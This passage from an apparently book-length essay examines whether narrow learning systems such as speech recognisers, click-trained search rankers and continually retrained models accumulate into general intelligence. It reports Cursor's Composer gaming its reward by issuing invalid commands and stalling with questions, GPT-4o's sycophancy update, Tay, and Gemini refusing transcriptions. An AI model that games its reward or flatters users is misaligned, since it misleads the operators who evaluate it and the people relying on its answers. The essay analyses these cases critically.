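Translation improved from almost nothing to a useful level over the same range. This is a gain in breadth, but it happened because the researchers had included 125,000 hours of speech with English translations. Training on more transcribed English would not have had the same effect. The researchers did find some transfer, since training on many languages and tasks at once helped large enough models.

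### Specialised and general recognisers

Speech recognition is now often one ability of a multimodal model, which handles sound or images as well as text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems in results updated in March 2026. The table shows some of its results for short English recordings.

| System | Type | Word error rate (%) | Seconds of audio transcribed per second |
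|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Specialised | 5.42 | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Recogniser with a large language model | 5.52 | 280 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | General | 6.02 | 151 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Specialised | 6.05 | 3,390 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Specialised | 7.44 | 146 |

Phi-4 and Parakeet are almost equally accurate, but Parakeet is more than 20 times as fast, so specialisation is useful even when it does not improve accuracy. Four of the six most accurate systems on the leaderboard combine an acoustic network with a large language model, so recognisers have improved partly by incorporating general text models.

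Google's Gemini is a stronger test of what a general model can do. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports a February 2026 ranking in which ElevenLabs's specialised Scribe v2 had a word error rate of 2.3% and Gemini 3 Pro had 2.9%, although Google had not trained Gemini specifically for transcription. On parliamentary speeches, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the benchmark, puts Gemini slightly ahead, at 1.7% against 1.8%. These results show that a general system can take over a narrow task almost completely. They are weak evidence for accumulation, because nothing in them suggests that practice at transcription produced Gemini's other abilities.

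Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* also presents a Gemini model specialised for transcription and reports a word error rate of 2.6%, again as measured by Artificial Analysis.

A general model can also fail in ways that an ordinary recogniser would not. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to transcribe some recordings, added descriptions of sounds to others, and in one case repeated part of its instructions. Good results on clear speech may not carry over to other conditions. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, Zoom and GPT-Live had similar error rates on quiet English (7.4% and 7.3%), but on whispered English Zoom's rate rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live's to 8.8%.

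Unusual voices also remain difficult. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested general models on people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or weak. For the four most severely affected speakers, GPT-4o's word error rate ranged from 45% to 75% across speakers and prompts. Prompting reduced the errors of OpenAI's models but did not consistently help Gemini. GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, but the result suggests that there are still reasons to adapt broadly trained models to individual speakers.

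Some specialised recognisers can now adapt without changing their weights. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of models for more than 1,600 languages. One version can transcribe a language absent from its training if a user supplies a few transcribed recordings as examples. This widens the range of languages it can handle, but its only task is still turning speech into text.

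## How search rankers learn from clicks

A misspelled word usually has one right correction, but a search query can match thousands of pages, with no agreed best order. A company can pay people to judge which pages suit which queries, though this is slow and expensive. Clicks are plentiful and almost free, but they are harder to interpret because a click only shows that someone chose a link from the ones they saw. They may not have found the page useful, and they may have missed a better one further down.

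In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims proposed a way to learn from clicks without treating each one as a judgment of the page. For every search, his program records the query, the ranking it showed, and the links the user clicked. In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine", gets ten links, and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7.

Joachims assumes that people read a list of results from the top. This user must then have seen link 2 and passed over it before clicking on link 3, so link 3 probably suits the query better. The user also passed over links 2, 4, 5 and 6 before clicking on link 7. The three clicks therefore give five preferences:

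- link 3 over link 2
- link 7 over link 2
- link 7 over link 4
- link 7 over link 5
- link 7 over link 6

The clicks don't rank links 1, 3 and 7 against each other, because the user chose all three. They also give no information about links 8 to 10, which the user may never have looked at. Every preference of this kind favours a lower link over a higher one, so the method can find faults in a ranking but cannot confirm that any part of it is right.

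### Turning preferences into a ranking

The ranker scores each page by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. Suppose there are only two features: how well the title matches the query, from 0 to 1, and whether the page is in Google's top ten, which counts as 1 or 0. Link 3 has the values 0.9 and 0, and link 2 has 0.5 and 1. If both weights are 1, link 3 scores 0.9 and link 2 scores 1.5, although link 3 should rank higher. If the weights are 5 and 1, link 3 scores 4.5 and link 2 scores 3.5.

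Joachims chose the weights with a ranking support vector machine. This method asks for the preferred link to win each pair by at least 1 point, and calls the amount by which it misses this target the "slack". It then looks for the weights that minimise

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (sum of the slacks).

The first term keeps the weights small. Without it, the program could reach any margin just by making every weight larger. The constant C sets how much a missed target matters. If C is 10, the weights 1 and 1 give a total of 1 + 10 × 1.6 = 17, while the weights 5 and 1 give 13 + 0 = 13, so the method chooses the second pair over the first.

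However, the smallest weights that satisfy this one preference are about 0.34 and −0.86. The negative weight would penalise a page for being in Google's top ten, and one click is not enough evidence for that. Joachims used many preferences, and for each clicked link he added 50 artificial ones that placed it above randomly chosen links. The artificial preferences kept the new ranking fairly close to the old ones.

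### The first trials

Joachims tested the method on Striver, a search engine he built that sent each query to Google, MSN Search, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot and ranked the links they returned. He first trained it on 112 of his own queries from October 2001. As he added training queries, the share of preferences it got wrong on queries held back for testing fell to about 10%, well below the error rates of Google and MSN Search.

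He then opened Striver to about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund. Within three weeks he had 260 queries with at least one click, and he trained the ranker on those. To compare the trained ranker with another ranking, he merged their two lists so that anyone reading from the top would see almost the same number of links from each. Users could not tell which list a link came from. If they clicked on more links from one list, he counted that search as a win for that list.

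| Compared with | Learned ranking won | Other ranking won | Tie | No clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSN Search | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Simple merger of the five engines | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Striver had an advantage over Google because it could draw on Google's results and those of four other engines. But the simple merger had the same advantage, and the learned ranking beat it as well as Google, so the clicks improved the ranking.

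The program, whose users were computer scientists in Dortmund, gave extra weight to German sites and to CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, as one would expect. A different group would have needed different weights.

### Learning from a second search

Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, extracted more information from the logs by learning from reworded queries, much as Amazon later did with rephrased requests to Alexa. If people who search a library's website for "special collections" often then search for "rare books", a page that answers the second query may also be relevant to the first.

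Radlinski and Joachims drew on a study that tracked the eyes of 36 students as they used Google. The students mostly read from top to bottom, and they usually looked at both of the top two results and at the result just below the last one they clicked. From this, the researchers worked out several rules for inferring preferences. They asked five judges to rank the pages that another 16 people had come across, and checked how often each rule agreed with the judges.

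| Inference from the clicks | Agreement with judges (%) |
|---|---|
| A clicked link is better than the links skipped above it | 78.2 |
| A clicked first link is better than an unclicked second link | 63.4 |
| A link clicked after rewording is better than links skipped in an earlier search that had a click | 68.0 |
| A link clicked after rewording is better than the top two results of an earlier search that had no click | 84.5 |
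| One judge compared with another | 86.4 |

Guessing would agree with the judges half the time. The best rule agreed with them almost as often as a second judge did, which strongly supports the idea that clicks contain usable information about relevance.

The researchers built a search engine for the Cornell University Library's website and collected 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks. These gave 120,134 preferences, of which only 45,610 came from considering each search on its own. The ranker had a weight for each pairing of a query word with a page, so it could learn to show a page that did not contain the word.

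Nearly all of these preferences favoured a lower result over a higher one, so the program could have satisfied most of them by reversing the original ranking. Radlinski and Joachims prevented this by requiring a minimum positive weight for a high position in the original ranking. They based this requirement on their own knowledge that the original ranking was reasonable, which the program could not have learned from the clicks.

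In a live test over the winter of 2004–05, users preferred the new ranking in 32% of searches and the original in 20%, with no preference in the rest. They also preferred it to a ranking trained without the reworded queries, by 17% to 13%. The program had learned to answer "lexus" with the page for the Lexis-Nexis database, and "oed" with a page linking to the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

The program was less successful with the query "ndlf", which people typed to find the website of the National Digital Library Foundation. The original engine returned old meeting notes. Users kept skipping these, so the program moved them down the list. But the engine had never indexed the foundation's main page, so no number of clicks could have made it appear, and someone had to add it.

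### Position bias

A link near the top of a page gets more clicks partly because more people see it. This effect is called position bias. If people click only on links they have looked at, then

P(click) = P(user looks at the position) × P(click given that the user looks).

To estimate the second factor, which describes the link itself, a program can divide the link's clicks by the probability that people looked at its position. Suppose that in 1,000 searches, link A is in first place, where everyone sees it, and gets 300 clicks. Link B is in fifth place, where only 20% of people look, and gets 100. The corrected figures are 300/1.0 = 300 for A and 100/0.2 = 500 for B. Half the people who saw B clicked on it, compared with 30% for A, so B should move up.

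The company still has to find out how often people look at each position, which it can do by moving links around at random in a small share of searches. If link A gets 300 clicks per 1,000 searches in first place and 60 in fifth, people look at fifth place about 20% (60/300) as often as first.

The correction becomes unreliable far down the list. If only one person in 1,000 looks at position 80, a single click there counts as 1,000, so a stray click could put a poor page near the top. Engineers can cap the size of the correction, but this brings back some of the bias.

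Dividing by the probability of looking also corrects only for whether people look, and position may affect clicks in other ways. The students in the eye-tracking study looked at the first and second results almost equally often, yet were much more likely to click on the first. That may be because Google had put the better page first. But people may also click on the first result because they trust a search engine to put the best page there, and the correction would leave that effect in the data.

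### How an early lead sustains itself

A ranker that ignores position bias can keep a poor ranking in place. Suppose it orders links A and B by total clicks, and the two are equally good, so 30% of the people who see either one click on it. If A starts in first place, where everyone sees it, and B starts in fifth, where only 20% do, A gets 300 clicks per 1,000 searches and B gets 60. A's lead grows by 240 clicks with every 1,000 searches, which keeps it on top although B is just as good. Even if everyone who saw B clicked on it, B would get only 200 clicks per 1,000 searches and stay below A.

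Joachims reports that the ranking strongly affects which links people click. LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages, used three ranking methods that people had judged to differ substantially in quality. Over about 1,400 queries for each method, the average position of clicked links was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. These averages are so close that, taken at face value, they would have made the methods look equally good. People seem to have clicked the most promising links among those they saw, whether the list was good or bad.

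The LASER figures cover only half of the loop, the effect of ranking on clicks. In the Cornell trial, clicks changed the ranking and improved it, and Radlinski and Joachims expected further rounds of training to improve it more. So the loop does not have to go wrong. Whether it does depends largely on how the program interprets clicks and whether users ever get a chance to see lower links.

### Experimenting on live traffic

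Giving lower links that chance means sometimes showing a result that does not currently look best. A contextual bandit is a program that uses a rule to do this. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because the program resembles a gambler who faces several machines and can learn what each one pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the program also considers the situation, such as the user's language or previous search.

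Suppose a simple search ranker can put either a page about the car or a page about the animal first when people search for "jaguar" soon after looking up a zoo. It currently rates the car page higher.

1. It shows the car page with probability 0.9 and the animal page with probability 0.1, and records which probability it used.
2. After 1,000 searches, the car page has had 900 showings and 270 clicks, and the animal page has had 100 showings and 50 clicks.
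3. It divides each number of clicks by the probability of showing that page. This gives 270/0.9 = 300 for the car page and 50/0.1 = 500 for the animal page.
4. It now shows the animal page with probability 0.9 to people who have just looked up a zoo.

For people who have just read car reviews, the same program might still favour the car page. A program that always showed the page with the most clicks would have kept the car page first for both groups, because it would never have tried the alternative.

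Experiments give some people a worse result than the program could have given them. The program can also test only the pages that engineers let it try, and engineers decide which facts about the user count as context and what counts as success. If success means a click, the bandit will find the page that attracts the most clicks, which may not be the most useful one.

### What the Google case disclosed

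The US antitrust case against Google revealed much about how the company uses clicks. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies described Google's data in some detail, because the court had to decide which data rivals should get.

Google keeps what the court calls a "super query log", named Glue. For each search, it records the query, the user's location, language and device type, the results on the page, and what the user did with them, including clicks, hovers and time spent. An important part of Glue is Navboost, which counts the clicks each web page received for each query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, as saying that Navboost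 is "just a big table".

Navboost uses 13 months of searches from around the world. In its 2024 findings, the court calculated that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive that much data. The court found that Google's exclusive contracts with phone makers and browser developers had unlawfully strengthened the feedback loop between users, data and search quality.

A table of past clicks helps little with a query that nobody has typed before. For rare queries, Google relies more on models such as RankEmbed, a neural network that can match a query to a page even when they use different words. Google trains it on a share of 70 days of search logs (the percentage is blacked out in the opinion) and on human raters' scores of search results. RankEmbed gives better results than earlier ranking models with only a hundredth of the data, which shows that a better method can make up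 for a great deal of data.

People at Google still decide much of how the ranking works. The US Department of Justice published notes of an interview with H.J. Kim, who spent many years developing Navboost. He described three basic signals: the links to a page, the words on it, and how long users who clicked on it stayed before returning to the results. Engineers combine these into a relevance score in a "relatively hand-crafted way", according to the notes. In another passage that Search Engine Roundtable quotes, engineers are said to have designed almost every signal by hand, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, so that they can analyse and adjust it.

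Much of the ranking does not come from clicks. Google derives most of its measure of a page's quality from the page itself. An important part of that measure is PageRank, which depends on the links between pages. Human raters also give Google a measure of search quality separate from user clicks.

### Attractive and useful pages

Google has good reason to keep this separate check. According to other interview notes from the US Department of Justice, the company avoids simply predicting clicks because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor guide to whether a change helps users. Joachims raised the problem of manipulation in 2002, noting that it was unclear how much one person could influence his ranker by repeatedly clicking the same links.

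Genuine clicks can mislead a ranker too. People choose a link from its title and a short extract, before reading the page. A page that promises to cure back pain in five minutes may get more clicks than a more measured page with better advice. A ranker that maximises clicks would then move the first page up. Correcting for position would not help, because people who see both links are more likely to click on the first page's.

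Measuring how long people stay catches some of these cases. If 80 of the 100 people who open the page return to the results within a few seconds, they probably did not find what they wanted. But someone looking for a shop's opening hours may find them and leave just as quickly, while another reader may spend several minutes on a page because it is confusing. Each measure only approximates usefulness, and people have to judge how closely.

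### Clicks and general models

The court found that Google does not use click and query data in the main training of its Gemini models. Google considered doing so but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. The court also cited testimony that Microsoft and OpenAI do not use such data for this purpose. This seems to count against Kevin Kelly's 2009 suggestion that clicks were a route to general intelligence, because if he were right, we would expect the companies with the most clicks to use them to build their most general systems.

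Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, also distinguished search from the language model when he testified about Google's click data. In a passage the US Department of Justice showed in its closing slides, he said the data would help OpenAI build the search part of its product, but the language model was "a different piece and we need no help with that". OpenAI had an interest in getting the data, so he had little reason to understate its value.

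This is fairly direct evidence against what Kelly claims about clicks, but not against what he claims about the links people add to the web. Google does use some "Search data" to adapt a Gemini model to write the AI Overviews that appear above its search results. The plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was, how much Google used, or how much difference it made.

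## What a system changes in itself and what its operators change

In *Adaptive Software*, Norvig and Cohn define the term as software that "uses available information about changes in its environment to improve its behavior". The program is supposed to handle the change while it runs, without a programmer. One example that fits this definition well is a program from Harlequin, the software company where both worked, that assigned mobile phone calls to radio channels and adjusted to changes in calling patterns. Another example, an experimental switch for sending video to people's homes, fits less well. The telecommunications company that requested it wanted to add functions and redefine old ones without interrupting the service. Harlequin built a switch that could be changed while it ran, but people made the changes.

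These examples show two kinds of change. Adaptation in use occurs when a deployed system changes its own stored values by a rule fixed in advance, without a person deciding on that change. Adaptation by operators occurs when the people responsible for a system change its data, objective, design or released version.

Goertzel treats the need for human reconfiguration as a sign that a system is narrow, in contrast to humans, who can adapt themselves to many changes in their goals or circumstances. How well this test works depends on which changes count. A speech recogniser can adjust to a new voice within minutes without being reconfigured, but it cannot adjust to a request to rank web pages. If adaptive software is an early stage on a continuum toward general intelligence, it should gradually come to make more of the changes that operators now make.

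### The update rule and the choices around it

A system that adapts in use repeatedly applies the formula

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), D(t)).

Here θ(t) is the stored values at time t, D(t) is the usage data that have arrived since the last update, and U is the update rule, the fixed procedure that computes new stored values from the current ones and the usage data. In the toy speller that learned what "carot" means, θ is the single number w, D(t) is one acceptance or rejection, and U replaces w with w + 0.01 × (y − w).

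People choose U. They also choose the objective, the function set (everything the program could compute under some setting of θ), and the release (the version users get), all of which are given in the formula.

| System | What changes | How fast | Who can alter the rule | Kind of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dictionary that adds words its user keeps typing | A list of words | At once | The developer | In use |
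| Speaker profile | A transform that shifts stored averages | After about a minute of speech | The developer | In use |
| Speller retrained every night | All the weights | Daily | The operator's engineers | Mixed |
| Ranker trained on logged clicks | The weights on features of pages | With each release | The operator's engineers | By operators |
| Live bandit | The estimated value of each option | After each batch of searches | The operator's engineers | In use |
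| Chat model with memory | Saved notes, while the weights stay the same | During or after a conversation | The provider | In use for the notes, by operators for the weights |

Users cannot alter the rule in any of these systems. Someone who deletes a word from a personal dictionary changes θ, but the program keeps adding words by the same rule.

The nightly speller can fall into either category, depending on how new versions are released. If a script retrains it on the day's corrections, tests the result and releases it when the score has gone up, no person decides on the change, so this is adaptation in use. If an engineer has to approve each version, the same training counts as adaptation by operators. A company could also release new versions automatically but have staff watch the results and reverse a bad one.

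### The bounded-adaptation argument

If U, the objective and the function set all stay fixed, and U always returns permitted values, then stored values that start within the permitted set will stay there, whatever the usage data. The toy speller's rule is the same as 0.99w + 0.01y, a weighted average of w and y. Since y is always 0 or 1, a w that starts between 0 and 1 stays between them. After a billion responses, w may estimate very accurately how often "carot" means "carrot", but it cannot estimate anything else.

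The same reasoning applies to larger systems. A conventional speller takes a typed string and returns a corrected one, while a ranker takes a query and a collection of pages and returns an order. If the speller's function set contains nothing that orders pages, more usage data can improve the speller but can't turn it into a ranker, so someone would have to write different software. This is a strong argument against Kevin Kelly's version of the accumulation claim, because clicks change only D(t).

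However, the argument rules out only functions outside the system's function set, and some function sets are very broad. If Agüera y Arcas is right that next-word prediction covers any task people can write down, the functions available to a large enough language model include correcting, ranking and playing chess, and the argument rules out only what text cannot express.

To become general, a system needs both a rich function set and an objective that requires broad knowledge. Google's neural speller could probably compute many things besides corrections, but training on corrections does not steer U toward them. Predicting all kinds of internet text does require broad knowledge, because learning some chess helps a model predict the next move in a commentary, and learning some arithmetic helps it predict the last line of a calculation.

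The bound is therefore tight for a conventional speller and very loose for a large language model trained on varied text. That looseness weakens the argument as a general claim about learning from a fixed rule. But it gives little support to the idea that spellers grow into general systems, because replacing a speller's function set and objective with a language model's is adaptation by operators.

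### Retraining several times a day

A system can also combine a rich function set with a narrow objective. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it for the programmer to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and that the company retrains it on programmers' responses to the suggestions.

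Jain gives a simplified version of the objective. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The update rule makes rewarded choices more likely and penalised ones less likely, so the model learns to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The rule needs data from the version it is adjusting, so Cursor has to give each new version to users before it can take the next step. A full round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

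The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. Programmers benefit from fewer distractions, but under the bounded-adaptation argument, this is the kind of improvement we would expect from a narrow objective, even with a rich function set.

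Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each round, the company converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and runs tests before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

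Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. It often has to issue commands, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid commands. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Staff fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward again.

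In both cases the update rule was working as designed, because Composer was earning more reward. The fault was in the objective, and applying U further could not have corrected it. Amazon's staff had to intervene for a similar reason when Alexa's table of rewrites began to undo its own repairs.

Other companies may soon use similar loops. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, sells a platform that collects data on how well a customer's model performs and automatically retrains the model. Its founders say they keep people in control of the training because unsupervised self-improvement could be dangerous.

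### Flattery in GPT-4o, and Tay

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by rating their responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI did not separate the effects of these changes, so the user ratings were probably one cause among several.

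Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model, so the company released it on 24 and 25 April. By that Sunday, staff had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

Users supplied only the ratings. OpenAI's staff chose to turn those ratings into a reward, released the flattering chatbot that resulted, and then withdrew it. An automatic rule that released whichever version users liked in trials would probably have kept the flattering one, so in this case the staff both caused the problem and were needed to fix it.

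Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that the company put on Twitter in March 2016, is an older warning about learning from users, but it is weaker evidence about adaptation in use than its reputation suggests. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* (2016). Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages and Microsoft took it offline. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) explains that a user could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. A program can do that without changing any stored value, so at least some of the offensive messages required no learning.

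### Why most language models keep fixed weights

Cursor's update schedule is unusual. Most providers update their language models centrally every few weeks or months, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes, and do not adjust the weights after each conversation.

Between updates, a language model adapts through its context, which is the text it receives as input. This includes the provider's instructions, any documents the user supplied, and the conversation so far. If a user explains that "the Hamburg job" means a certain contract, the model can use the phrase correctly from then on, because the explanation is part of every later input. The weights stay the same, and the information disappears when the conversation ends.

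Memory features get around this by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations. The notes, m, change by m(t+1) = U(m(t), D(t)), while θ stays fixed. This is adaptation in use, and it can have surprisingly broad effects because a language model can follow written instructions. If someone saves the note "When I paste a list of links, put the most useful first," the chat model then acts as a small search ranker. This is consistent with the bounded-adaptation argument, because the function set already included ranking, the model's earlier training made it able to follow the instruction, and the note only determines when it does so.

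Saved notes can also make a system's behaviour worse. OpenAI found that a user's saved memories increased flattery in some cases, but it had no evidence that they did so generally.

One reason to leave a model's weights unchanged is that people check the model before they rely on it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the tests, security reviews and outside approvals of a released model all apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use if the operator changes those weights. The paper argues that this is a bigger drawback of learning after release than the computing time. It proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the released file, with a proof that training cannot take the weights outside a permitted set. The proof has the same form as the argument about the toy speller, but here the bound is an advantage.

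### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

Continual learning means learning new things during deployment without losing old abilities, and neural networks are bad at it. The best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned earlier. Suppose two tasks share a weight, and the first works best when it is 1 and the second when it is 0. If each step of training on the second task moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 0, it will be about 0.005 after 50 steps, and the value the first task needed will be lost. A large network can spread its knowledge among many weights, but new training still changes weights that old abilities depend on. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger.

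A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its performance had fallen to around or below that of a linear network, a much simpler program that only adds up weighted inputs. They tested the network on the pair it had just trained on, so forgetting older pairs cannot explain the decline.

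In another experiment, the researchers added new kinds of image five at a time and kept training the network on the old ones. At first the network benefited from its earlier training. After 40 kinds it began to do worse than a network trained from scratch on the same images, and by 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant learning to walk improved for about 3 million training steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

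In the image and walking experiments, many units in the networks had become almost inactive. To fix this, Dohare and colleagues designed a new update rule that resets a tiny share of the least-used units to new random values at each step. The networks then stayed able to learn, apparently indefinitely, so the problem is not inherent in neural networks, though it does seem to be inherent in some standard update rules.

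These were small networks, and the researchers considered a similar study of large language models too expensive. They report that when developers have a lot of new data to add, they usually start again with a fresh network and train it on everything, old and new, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

### Writing facts into a language model

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model on one fact at a time, then asked new questions about the first nineteen. For some questions the model only had to recall the fact, while for others it had to use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

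When the researchers trained the model by repeating each fact in two fixed formats, it answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model scored 91% when given the relevant fact in its prompt, though under more lenient grading. This helps explain why providers rely so much on putting information in the context.

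The way the model learned the later facts mattered more than the way it learned the fact in question. In a second experiment, the researchers taught it one fact and then ten others:

| Training for the first fact | Training for the ten later facts | Questions about the first fact answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | Repeated statements | 9.0 |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8 |
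| Repeated statements | Varied examples | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2 |

The model often kept some trace of a forgotten fact but could not use it to answer questions. Among facts on which the model failed every question after training on repeated statements, a median of 69% of the original increase in the fact's probability remained. A better method might recover such knowledge, although results from a model this small are limited evidence about the largest ones.

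In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce forgetting by updating the weights in different parts of a model at different frequencies. In an ordinary language model, the context changes constantly and most of the weights never change after training. Their model also has parts that change at intermediate rates. During use, the faster parts take in new information. During a "sleep" phase, the model activates spare weights in a slower part and trains them to reproduce what a faster part has learned. It then writes practice material, which they call dreaming, and trains on the most useful examples.

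The researchers trained models on short passages, then asked them questions about the passages without showing the text again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4 | 32.0 |
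| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four update speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain came from the self-written practice material, and the advantage over SEAL was only 2 to 3 points. The model was also trained on all 200 passages in a single run, so these results do not show whether knowledge survives a long series of separate updates, which was the problem in O'Neill's experiments. In a closer test, the model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other, and the best version did almost as well as when it learned each alone.

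The sleep method still fits the formula for adaptation in use. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that, according to Google, the method uses a fixed architecture and training rules that people define. But the function set is very rich, so we can infer little from this about what such a model could eventually learn.

A preprint from November 2026 is harder to fit into the formula. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at six US universities gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights and to graded answers to practice maths problems. The model could not use ordinary training tools and had to decide which weights to change. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. U was not a fixed procedure here, because the model worked out each edit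 itself. If a model could keep doing this, the bounded-adaptation argument would lose one of its premises.

So far the evidence for that is thin. In the main set of eight sessions, the model submitted only three edits. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model that edits itself in this way, which would leave the decision to release it with the operators.

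### How the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An explanatory passage in the Act describes adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use. The word "may" means a program with fixed weights can also count as an AI system.

Adaptiveness matters more in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and education. A provider must normally have such a system reassessed after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

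The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical software. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer should list the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The plan can cover both automatic updates and updates that staff carry out.

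Both sets of rules therefore distinguish between planned and unplanned changes, whether a program or a person makes them. The FDA also expects changes under a plan to keep the device within its intended use. A company whose software detects tumours in chest scans might get advance approval to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company would generally need to go back to the FDA to make the same software detect broken ribs.

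## Combining many narrow components into one system

A company that wants its tumour detector to find broken ribs as well could leave the detector unchanged and add a second program for ribs. It would then need a router, the part of a composite system that decides which component handles which piece of a task. The simplest form of the accumulation claim is that engineers can keep adding separate narrow components indefinitely and let the router combine them. A menu could serve as the router for two medical programs, but routing requests in ordinary language among thousands of programs is much harder.

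### What the router does

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, used ChatGPT as a router for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Most of these models did one job, such as finding objects in a picture or reading text aloud. One user supplied a picture of a person and asked for a new picture in the same pose, with a spoken description. The system handled such requests in four stages:

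1. **Planning.** The router received the request, the conversation so far, a list of the available types of task, and some worked examples. It returned a list of tasks, each with its inputs and the tasks that had to finish first. For the pose request, it listed six.
2. **Choosing components.** For each task, the system shortlisted the most downloaded models of the right type. The router read their descriptions and picked one.
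3. **Running them.** Where a task needed an earlier result, the plan contained a placeholder, which the system replaced with the finished picture or text. Tasks that did not depend on each other ran at the same time.
4. **Answering.** The router received the plan, the chosen models and their results, and wrote a reply.

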